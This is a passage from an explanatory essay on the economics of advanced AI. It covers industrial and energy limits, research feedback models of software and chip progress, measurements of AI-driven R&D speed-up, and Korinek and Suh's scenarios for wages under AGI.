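Binder's chip costs are low partly because a $425,000 share of a data center replaces about 130 workers in the model, or about $3,300 per worker. If AI needed a thousand times more computing than the central estimate for the human brain, each worker would cost over $3 million to replace. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

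The estimate for robots has a similar problem with prices. Binder assumes a humanoid robot that costs $30,000 and works around the clock. If its work is worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in six weeks. But $30 is a human wage. Once robots were plentiful, an hour of their work would sell for much less, and the payback would take longer. This matters little for Binder's overall result, because growth mostly depends on other machinery. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy could still double in about a year and a half with everything reinvested.

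Robots may also arrive later than capable software. Growiec and colleagues think it may take longer to replace human hands than human brains, which would temporarily benefit manual workers. Binder, however, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that the hardware is already good enough, because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s.

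In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold in the meantime if AI directed human manual workers. They multiply a doubling of each worker's productivity, a tripling from better-run organizations and another doubling from people moving into manual jobs. They are unsure of the size of each gain, and the estimate depends most on the gain from better organization.

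Even once robots are good enough, factories will need time to build them. Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, under aggressive assumptions, factories could be making 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030. If each robot worked around the clock, a year's production could do the work of roughly 20 to 60 million full-time employees. That would be enough to change manufacturing, but at that rate it would take many years to replace the world's manual workers, unless production kept doubling.

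### Energy, minerals and climate

The power sector takes longer than other essential industries to produce enough to replace its own capital. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that a power sector built on today's solar panels needs 1.6 years, while makers of machine tools need about a month. In an economy without fossil fuels, electricity would therefore limit how fast industry could grow.

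Binder's maximum growth rate assumes that everything is reinvested and that there are no construction delays. Solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers it from 120 to 57 percent a year. Binder has since agreed with a commenter that four hours is not enough. Binder thinks panels designed to last only one year could within days generate as much energy as it took to make them, but they would rely on solar cells that no one yet makes at scale.

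Minerals are a weaker limit. Copper ore today contains about 0.5 percent copper, and in an economy ten times as large it might contain 0.15 percent. That is close to the point where the energy needed for extraction jumps a hundredfold or more. But aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, and aluminum ore is plentiful. Oil would run short much sooner, because building an economy four times today's size would use up most of the reserves.

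Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures now. Energy use could grow 15 percent a year for 57 years before reaching that limit, but would reach it in under twelve years if it doubled annually.

If the energy came from fossil fuels, it would harm the climate long before that. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, add AI to DICE, a widely used model of how the economy and the climate affect each other. Without AI, growth in GDP per person slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100. If AI resembles earlier information technology, growth settles at about 2.1 percent, and if it resembles the Industrial Revolution, growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. With little effort to cut emissions, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100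 in the information technology case and 0.8°C in the Industrial Revolution case, which brings total warming in the latter to 4.2°C.

The resulting climate costs cancel about a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second. With an optimal carbon tax, they cancel less than 4 percent in either case. Cutting emissions also raises the return on AI investment, which climate damage would otherwise reduce. In the faster case, the optimal share of output invested in AI reaches 12.7 percent by 2100 if warming is kept below 2°C, compared with 5.1 percent if little is done about emissions.

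Even the faster case in Ye and colleagues' model has far slower growth than Binder's. Most of the damage also comes late in the century, so it would do little to slow a boom in the next fifteen years. A government that restricted fossil fuels to prevent the damage could slow the boom much sooner, because new factories would have to wait for solar or nuclear power.

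## AI that speeds up research

Binder's estimates of how fast factories could multiply assume today's production methods. AI that does research would improve those methods, including the ones used to build AI. That could bring either a short burst of progress or growth that keeps speeding up, depending on how much of the research AI does and how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### How research turns into growth

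Growth models with a research sector usually assume that technology improves at the rate

g = θ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology and R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) reflects how productive research is in general. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same researchers make progress half as fast once technology has doubled.

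Economists call the model semi-endogenous when β is above zero. Research drives growth, but growth slows if the number of researchers stays fixed, so lasting growth requires ever more research input. In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research input, where r = λ/β. This means technology doubles r times each time total past research effort doubles.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured the returns to research in several industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Over that period, transistor counts doubled about twenty times and research effort doubled about four times, so r, the ratio of the two, is roughly 5 for chips. For the US economy as a whole, the paper's estimates imply an r of about 0.3.

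Countries have kept growth steady by moving a rising share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever. AI systems that do research could multiply much faster than people.

### When AI does the research

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, which includes training algorithms, data and everything else that isn't a chip. The stock of chips is fixed. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so research input grows in step with A. The equation becomes

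g = θ × A^(λ − β)

with the stock of chips now included in θ. If r is below one, ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply, and progress fades. If r is exactly one, progress is steady. If r is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
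|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 years | 122 years |
| 0.8 | 2.5 years | 17 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. They take 17 years if r is 0.8 and 7.5 years if r is 1.2, so crossing the threshold of one shortens the time less than one might expect. In the formula, software becomes infinitely good after about 15 years if r is 1.2, and after about 50 if r is 1.05. The test is also stricter than reality because it holds the stock of chips fixed. If r is 0.8 but the stock of chips keeps growing, software progress settles at four times the growth rate of the chips.

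The growth of the world's population once accelerated. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives its successive doubling times since the year 0 as roughly 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The paper also collects Epoch AI's estimates of r for software: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for automated problem solvers.

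The estimates count only savings in computing power. Better software also makes AI more capable, which raises r, while a shortage of computing power for experiments lowers it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) allow for both and estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Every row of the table falls within that range. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50 percent, leaving aside regulation and other human choices that might slow it.

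Progress can accelerate even if AI does only part of the research. If AI does a share f of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution across tasks is one, progress accelerates when f × r is above one. With an r of 1.2, AI would have to do 83 percent of software research. If chip research has an r of 5, AI would have to do only 20 percent of it, provided that spending on chips doesn't fall.

### Several kinds of research at once

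Better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip research. Both make the economy richer, and a richer economy can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) combines these effects in one model. Aghion, Jones and Jones had earlier described runaway AI progress with a single equation and a single parameter. The 2026 model instead has a network of research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive.

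The model contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, which increases the number and quality of AI workers. In the economic loop, AI workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. If the two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, growth becomes explosive, which in this paper means the growth rate keeps rising.

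A simplified version of this condition assumes that AI does a share f of the tasks in every activity and that the effective number of AI workers rises by 1 percent. Research input then rises by f percent. Given time, chips improve by 5f percent and software by 1.2f percent, and each improvement adds that much to the effective number of AI workers. Once ordinary capital has grown to match, the goods and services AI workers produce raise output by f percent. Research on all other technology raises output by about another 0.5f percent. The 0.5 is the r of 0.3 for that research divided by a labor share of 0.6, because better technology also leads to more capital.

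If the extra output goes into chips in the usual proportion, the initial 1 percent rise leads to a further rise of 7.7f percent. If this further rise is more than 1 percent, each round of growth is bigger than the last.

| Work that AI does | Weight | 13% of tasks everywhere | All software research, 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| Chip research | 5 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
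| Other research | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Total (explosive above 1) | 7.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The simplified threshold is about 13 percent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the four economists' summary for general readers, reports the same figure from their full model. The full model needs only three kinds of data: today's labor share, the rate at which ideas get harder to find in each field, and the share of tasks automated in each sector. The economists take the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues and from a 2024 study of algorithmic progress in language models. In their calibration, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, compared with five times in the simplified version.

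The effect of automation is small at first and then rises steeply, because the rounds of feedback add up. If each round is half as large as the one before, the total is twice the original effect, and if each is nine-tenths as large, the total is ten times the original. In the model, automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and with another five percentage points, growth no longer settles at a steady rate.

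In one of the paper's simulations, AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date marks when growth would run into limits that the model leaves out.

The speed comes partly from AI's already rapid progress. The world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The computing power needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means software efficiency doubles in under eight months. With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.6, the software loop alone would make software efficiency infinite in a little over nine years, even without an initial jump in speed from automation.

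In the right-hand column of the table, software research contributes 1.2 of the total and everything else only about 0.3, so the result depends mainly on r for software. If that r were 0.6, well within Davidson and Houlden's range, the total would fall to about 0.9 and growth would stay finite. The 13 percent threshold depends mainly on chips, and would rise to between 17 and 18 percent if r for chips were 3.

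According to the paper, an economy only just above the threshold may take many decades to reach a singularity. The paper describes the six-year case as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### What bottlenecks change

All of these figures assume an elasticity of substitution of one between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. Under that assumption, automating 13 percent of tasks causes a singularity in the model. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the same share produces only a modest one-time gain. According to the ceiling formula, if 13 percent of tasks became completely free and the rest stayed human, output and research input could each rise by at most 22 percent.

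Davidson, Halperin and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Explosive growth then depends on the speed of automation as well as its level, and a level of 13 percent is no longer enough.

Fully automating software research would remove the bottleneck of human tasks in that sector, but not in the wider economy. If AI did 5 percent of tasks elsewhere and that share never grew, even unlimited AI would raise output by only about 8 percent, plus a little from faster research. A singularity in GDP therefore requires the improved software to take over much more of the remaining work. This seems likely for office work, but much less certain for work that depends on robots, permits or trust.

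Korinek now heads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute. In the Institute's model, faster research plays only a small role in GDP up to 2030.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion. A million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

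One common formula makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling research labor then speeds up progress by 46 percent if the computing power available for experiments stays the same. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives compute a larger exponent, about two-thirds. This leaves labor with an exponent of about a third, which cuts the effective r about threefold, to below one, so progress would fade if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

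However, better algorithms can also reduce the computing power an experiment needs. If researchers halve it, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Compute for experiments then effectively grows with software, as AI labor does, and the penalty disappears.

This only works if small experiments remain informative. If methods have to be tested on the largest models, and those models keep growing, the savings go into bigger experiments instead of more of them. Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 for r already includes a reduction for limited compute. In a separate review cited by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Eth and Davidson also allow for this limit and estimate that r is between 0.5 and 2.

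The disagreement is about the size of the reduction, and it is hard to settle with past data because AI companies increased staff and computing power together. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes an experiment that AI companies could run now, in which they would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and measure how much progress the researchers make.

### Physical work and physical limits

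Chip research needs laboratories and prototypes as well as thinking. Davidson's 2023 simulation of AI takeoff used an r of 5 for chips, which covers spending on all three. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs, so r falls to 3 if AI supplies only the thinking. They double it to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train more capable AI. They then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and somewhat further because many experts believe current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits.

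The size of these adjustments is mostly a matter of judgment, but r would have to fall a long way to drop below one. The estimated chance that chip research could sustain acceleration by itself is 65 percent, or 75 percent for chip research and software together.

Producing chips takes physical labor, so a feedback loop that includes chip factories also needs robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think this loop is the most likely to accelerate, with a probability of 80 percent, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better robot designs add to that growth. They put the chance at 90 percent for all three loops together. The chip production loop is also the slowest to start. A new algorithm can run on existing chips within days, while a better chip has to be manufactured first, perhaps in a new factory. These delays could easily add years to each round of feedback,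 though they don't change whether growth eventually accelerates.

An explosion in growth could still happen if research outside AI and chips stays slow, because that research contributes only 0.5 of the 7.7 in the simplified condition. Medicine could lag behind, since a drug trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years if AI designs it. Output might then soar without bringing the cures people had hoped for.

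Any software loop must also end eventually, since a given chip can do only so much useful work. As software approaches that limit, r falls below one and progress slows. Davidson estimated how far away the limit is mostly by asking people how far AI might exceed the human brain's efficiency and having others review the answers. In a reply to readers, Davidson called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should probably be much wider, which would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

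### How large a software explosion might be

Davidson and Houlden's model starts on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Its results depend mainly on three uncertain quantities: how much progress speeds up immediately, the value of r, and how far software is from its limits. The model combines many possible values of each. They find a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress at the current pace would happen in a single year, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

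The 60 percent figure is higher than the 50 percent chance that software progress accelerates by itself. The two are compatible because a large enough initial jump can compress several years of progress into one, even if the pace slows afterward.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate the scale with a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, of what a millionfold improvement in software would do. A company might begin with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast. After the improvement, it would have 30 million, thinking 120 times as fast and far more capable than any person. Davidson and Houlden call the model extremely basic and put little faith in its specific numbers.

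The probabilities also concern what AI can do, and not how much companies use it or what happens to GDP.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Most of these estimates date from before AI did much research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has since examined Anthropic, where AI does much research. A small team spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI.

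The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analyzed the index, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

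METR measured g, the speed of progress in the idea production function. Estimating how much research input rose requires further assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that models improve through both better software and more training compute, so software progress must have more than doubled, perhaps to two or three times its old pace. If labor and experiments matter equally, research labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, and Cotra's final guess is that research labor rose about ten times. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

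Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but such reports can be much too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about 1.55 times for the true gain behind an earlier claim of a fourfold one. It also estimates that a real fourfold gain in research labor would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast.

Few studies have yet measured directly how much AI speeds up research. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model. Those with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task and did not measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

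METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but more compute for experiments could explain part of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

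In the formula with exponents of 0.55 on labor and 0.45 on compute, making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labor if compute for experiments stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times as much if compute rises in proportion to labor. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' model, the extra chips would still be part of a feedback loop, but it would run through spending and chip factories, which can't speed up as easily as software.

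We can't infer r from any of this, because progress can double when AI takes over much of the research whether r is 0.5 or 2. The difference would appear later, once software has improved several times over and the easier ideas are gone. With r at 0.5 and no extra chips, progress would then start to slow. To estimate r, METR would need several more years of data or a much larger change in software, along with a good record of the labor and compute used.

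Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The assessment covers only AI development. Chip research has about four times the weight of software research in the simplified condition for explosive growth, and most chip research takes place at other companies, such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

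## Korinek and Suh's scenarios for AGI in 5 or 20 years

A task model needs a rule for which tasks machines take over and when. Jones and Tonetti based theirs on the past, while Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how hard they are for a machine. Machines take over the easiest tasks first and can do every task after 5 years, after 20 years, or never, depending on the scenario.

### Tasks ranked by complexity

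The tasks in the model are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and working out what a student is asking. Korinek and Suh assume that new jobs only recombine old tasks, so the list of tasks never changes. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, and reading and judging the answer, all of which people did before.

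Korinek and Suh prefer to measure a task's complexity by the computing power a machine needs for it. Walking over uneven ground takes far more than adding up a column in a spreadsheet, even though people walk without thinking. At any time, machines can do every task below a certain threshold of complexity and none above it. The threshold rises exponentially, as computing power has.

Human work may have a maximum complexity, because the brain's computing power is finite. Once the automation threshold passes that limit, machines can do everything people can, which is AGI. Alternatively, the distribution of tasks may have an infinite tail, so some harder work always remains. Korinek and Suh model this tail as a Pareto distribution, which means machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The tail can also represent work that society reserves for people, such as judging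 court cases.

Korinek had already set out these two views in the 2023 essay on scenario planning. If the brain's abilities are effectively unlimited, automation will keep moving workers into more complex tasks, as it has in the past. If the brain's abilities are limited, AI is catching up with them fast. We can't tell from economics which view is right, so Korinek advised governments to hedge, for example with a small basic income that they could scale up if wages fell.

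### The race between automation and capital

Machines are ordinary capital in this model, and one unit of capital does as much of any automated task as one worker. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is 0.5. At the start, machines do 61 percent of tasks, there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, and workers receive 66 percent of income.

Automating another task replaces scarce labor with plentiful capital, which raises output and pushes wages up, but it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. The crowding gets worse as human tasks run out, until there are more workers than those tasks can usefully employ and some have to compete with machines. Every worker then earns only what a unit of capital earns. With 4.6 units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks (4.6/5.6), whatever the elasticity of substitution.

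More capital raises wages because it makes labor scarce again. The table applies the paper's wage formula to different amounts of capital, with the starting wage set to 1.

| Share of tasks automated | Capital as at the start | Twice as much | Five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.90 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 1.19 | 3.10 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 1.74 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

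If capital stays the same, wages fall from the start, because they peak at 58 percent automation and the simulations begin just past that point. With five times as much capital, wages triple before they collapse. Without new capital, full automation would raise output by only 31 percent, and automation beyond 82 percent would add nothing.

Once machines can do every task, wages end up at the same low level however much people have saved. If the tail is infinite, they may never fall. With the paper's parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run, at 18 percent a year, when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks annually. If automation is any faster than that, capital can't keep up and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent, wages collapse even though some work stays human forever. (Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labor share must fall toward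 zero. The paper's proposition has it rising to one, which looks like a slip.)

Korinek and Suh describe this condition differently in two versions of the paper's abstract. In the National Bureau of Economic Research version, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, while in the other, the tail of complex tasks must be thick enough. For a threshold that rises at a given speed, these conditions are the same, because a thicker tail means that machines take over the remaining tasks more slowly.

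### Moving AGI from 20 years to 5

In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. In the AGI scenarios, the share of tasks that are automated rises in a straight line to 100 percent, by about 2 percentage points a year if AGI takes 20 years and about 8 if it takes 5. The two timelines come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 expected AGI in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

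| | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated after 5 years | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Long-run growth per year | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Wages | Keep rising | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Output after 20 years (start = 1) | 1.5 | about 11 | about 40 |

The figures for output after 20 years are approximate solutions using the paper's equations and parameters. By then, the economy that reached AGI in 5 years is nearly four times as large as the one that took 20. The ratio hardly changes afterward because both economies grow at the same rate.

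That rate comes from a short formula:

g = (A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10)/2 = 18%

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital after full automation, ρ (rho) is how much people discount the future each year, and δ (delta) is depreciation. η (eta) is how reluctant people are to consume less now in return for more later. The date of AGI doesn't appear in the formula, so under a shorter timeline fast growth starts earlier, but at the same rate.

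As in Trammell and Korinek's simplest case of full automation, the result depends heavily on A. If capital were worth 3.5 years of output, instead of the two years that an A of 0.5 implies, growth would be 7 percent. People also have to save 56 percent of output to sustain 18 percent growth, compared with about 26 percent to sustain 2 percent growth at the start. If they kept saving 26 percent after AGI, the economy would grow by only 3 percent a year. They save more in the model because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. The 18 percent figure therefore mostly reflects saving and the productivity of capital, and isn't an estimate of what AI can do.

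Wages collapse more than a decade earlier in the five-year AGI scenario than in the 20-year one. In both, they end up 64 percent below their starting level and stay there, because technology in the basic model improves only through automation. Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that a small share of the extra output could make up for the loss, though political agreement might be hard to reach. In the five-year scenario, returning wages to their starting level would take about a sixth of output in year 5 and 1 percent in year 20.

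A fourth scenario combines the two kinds of distribution. AI quickly automates a large block of work, such as office jobs, but an infinite tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse almost as early as in the five-year scenario, then start to recover around year 9, once the economy has accumulated enough capital to make labor scarce again. Early wage data would therefore not show whether wages will recover, which depends on whether that tail exists.

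### Scarce resources, faster research and slower automation

Korinek and Suh also add a resource that investment can't multiply, such as land or minerals, and give it 10 percent of income. Workers then fare much worse. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. Output eventually stops growing because the resource is fixed and TFP never rises in this model. Trammell and Korinek assumed that TFP keeps rising, and found that fixed resources need not prevent fast growth.

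Another variant lets machines do research, so that A itself grows. Once machines do enough of the work, growth becomes explosive, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. In the notation of the idea production function, with λ set to 1, this happens when

share of research automated > β × (1 − share of production automated)

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a β of about 3. With that value, if machines did 80 percent of production tasks, they would also have to do more than 60 percent of research to meet the condition. If they did only 61 percent of production tasks, the starting level, even fully automated research would not be enough to meet it. This condition, too, leaves out bottlenecks.

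Wages rise without limit in this variant because workers, though they earn no more than machines, still benefit when machines become more productive. If productivity (A) grew by 5 percent a year after the collapse, wages would return to their starting level in about 21 years. At 1 percent a year, this would take a century. Korinek and Suh think AI will probably speed up research and fixed resources will eventually slow growth, but they don't combine the two effects in one model.

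Governments could also slow automation deliberately. Korinek and Suh imagine a planner in the 20-year scenario who cares only about wage growth. The planner does nothing until year 14, when the labor share would start to fall rapidly, and from then on holds automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Wages keep growing exponentially. The economy loses little output at first, but in the long run it gives up almost everything it could have produced. Taxing part of that output and paying it to workers would sacrifice far less, if voters trusted the government to keep doing it.

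All of these variants treat workers as identical. If workers instead differ in the most complex task they can do, automation reaches them one after another, and an infinite tail of complex tasks protects only a shrinking group at the top.

### What the simulations leave out

Businesses in the simulations use a machine as soon as it can do a task and costs less than a worker. In the five-year scenario, output therefore grows by about a fifth in the first year. Korinek's 2024 paper lists several reasons people would keep jobs that machines could do. Robots take time to build, and much of what workers know is not written down. Some customers will distrust machines for years, and the law requires judges and company officers to be human. Korinek expects most of these barriers to weaken, but even a delay of a few years would matter a great deal in the five-year scenario. He expects consultants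 to lose their jobs sooner than government workers because consultants face more competition.

Full automation within five years would require machines to do physical work too, but Korinek writes in a footnote to the 2024 paper that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than that. If AI can do office work in five years but robots can't yet match human manual skills, the economy will look more like the scenario in which a block of work is automated and a tail of unautomated work remains.

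The model has no unemployment because workers switch tasks instantly and wages fall until every worker has a job. In a real economy, employers would lay people off, those people would spend less, and other businesses would lose customers. Output could then grow more slowly than in the simulations, even with the same machines.

The simulations also ignore the cost of compute. A task's complexity determines whether a machine can do it but not how much it costs, so the most demanding work needs no more capital than adding up a spreadsheet. They also assume that capital can switch instantly from one task to another, though a delivery van can't be turned into a data center.

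Korinek and Suh drop that last assumption in an extension where a sudden advance makes many tasks automatable but the necessary compute doesn't exist yet. At first, people keep doing the tasks, and a unit of compute earns as much as a worker. As companies add compute, wages fall. Once machines have replaced everyone in those tasks, wages start to rise again, while the return on compute drops until it matches the return on other capital. Korinek and Suh give no dates for these stages but say the adjustment may take a long time.

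### Korinek's later scenarios

If the five-year scenario had begun when the paper was published in March 2024, the economy would now be about 70 percent larger and wages would be collapsing. Actual US growth is close to 2 percent a year. This doesn't refute the scenario, because machines haven't taken over an extra 8 percent of all tasks each year, but anyone who still finds it plausible has to start the five years at a later date.

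Korinek has moved the dates more than once. In an April talk at the San Francisco Fed, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2025) put AGI 10 to 20 years away in the slower scenario and 2 to 5 years away in the faster one. Two months later, *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2025) gave about 10 years and 1 to 5 years. The June slides also define AGI more narrowly, as AI that can do essentially all economically valuable *cognitive* tasks. This leaves out the physical work that the 2024 simulations automate, so the newer dates can't simply replace the old ones in the model.

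In the April talk, Korinek also expected AGI to affect overall growth more slowly than in the simulations. The AI part of the economy would grow very rapidly, but it is small compared with GDP, so growth rates would take several years to show the full effects. Korinek expected robotics to be a major bottleneck, especially at first.

Korinek (2026), in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June, described two sources of faster growth: machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves. The 2024 simulations contain only the first. (Korinek presented the lecture as a personal view, based on research at the University of Virginia.)

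The lecture also considered what AGI would mean for central banks. In a machine economy, the interest rate that balances saving and investment would equal A − δ, which is 40 percent a year after inflation with the 2024 parameters. No modern central bank has dealt with a rate that high, and the figure is another reason to doubt that A would reach 0.5. Before the economy reaches that stage, Korinek sees investment in AI pushing interest rates up, while workers who fear for their jobs save more and push them down. The 2024 model leaves out the second effect, since nobody in it faces uncertainty.

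Korinek now separates a fast-growing machine economy from a human economy in which the "human touch" is the bottleneck. The price of machine-made goods keeps falling relative to that of human services. The 2024 model has only one final good, so its growth rate applies to everything people buy, and spending on human services can't slow measured GDP growth.

### How other researchers use the scenarios

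The extreme case in Korinek and colleagues' model for the Anthropic Institute lies far beyond most estimates of what AI will add to growth, so they use the 2023 and 2024 scenarios as a benchmark for it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) turn the 20-year scenario into a path for world GDP per person in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They criticize economic growth as a policy goal and warn that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment.

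In their version, growth rises in a straight line from 2.07 percent, the average since 1950, to 18 percent in 2045, and stays there. World GDP per person would be about 7 times today's level in 2045 and about 16 times in 2050. The straight line for growth is their own addition. Korinek and Suh instead assume that the *automation share* rises in a straight line and calculate growth from it, which gives output about 11 times the starting level after 20 years. Korinek and Suh's model also describes a single economy in which workers receive two-thirds of income and capital is plentiful. Applying it to the whole world assumes that Chad automates on the same schedule as California and that people everywhere end up saving more than half of output.

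O'Neill and colleagues plot this path next to four others. The first follows an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 1 percent to US GDP over ten years. They apply it to the world and continue the extra growth past those ten years, until 2050. The second comes from Goldman Sachs, and here they return growth to its old rate after ten years. The third uses the 30 percent growth in an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for human extinction, follows the Korinek and Suh path to 2030 and then drops to zero.

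O'Neill and colleagues document each of these choices in a supplement. But the chart itself shows five similar-looking lines without indicating that one comes from a calibrated model and another from an essay. It also omits the conditions behind the 18 percent figure, including the 56 percent saving rate.

The choice of variant matters even more for O'Neill and colleagues' argument, because they are concerned about the planet's limits but use a version of the model without such limits. In the same paper's version with fixed resources, growth eventually stops and wages fall to the return on capital.

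## The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for the US economy to 2030

The September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues for the Anthropic Institute treats what AI can do and how much people use it as separate inputs, unlike Korinek and Suh's simulations. It also assumes that people do all physical work, which is largely why it stops at 2030.

Anthropic sells the kind of AI the paper is about, and two of the paper's main inputs rely on records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The five authors write that their views are their own and that Claude helped with research and writing. Outsiders can check the results because the paper includes all its equations and an online "scenario explorer" lets anyone change the inputs.

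### The inputs

Five numbers describe AI in each scenario. The first is the share of the economy's tasks that AI could be used for, with each task weighted by the wages people earn from it. The second is diffusion, or how often people use AI for those tasks. The third is the productivity gain when they do. The fourth is the fraction of AI use in which AI does the task itself instead of helping a person do it. The fifth is the number of new human tasks that appear for each task AI automates.

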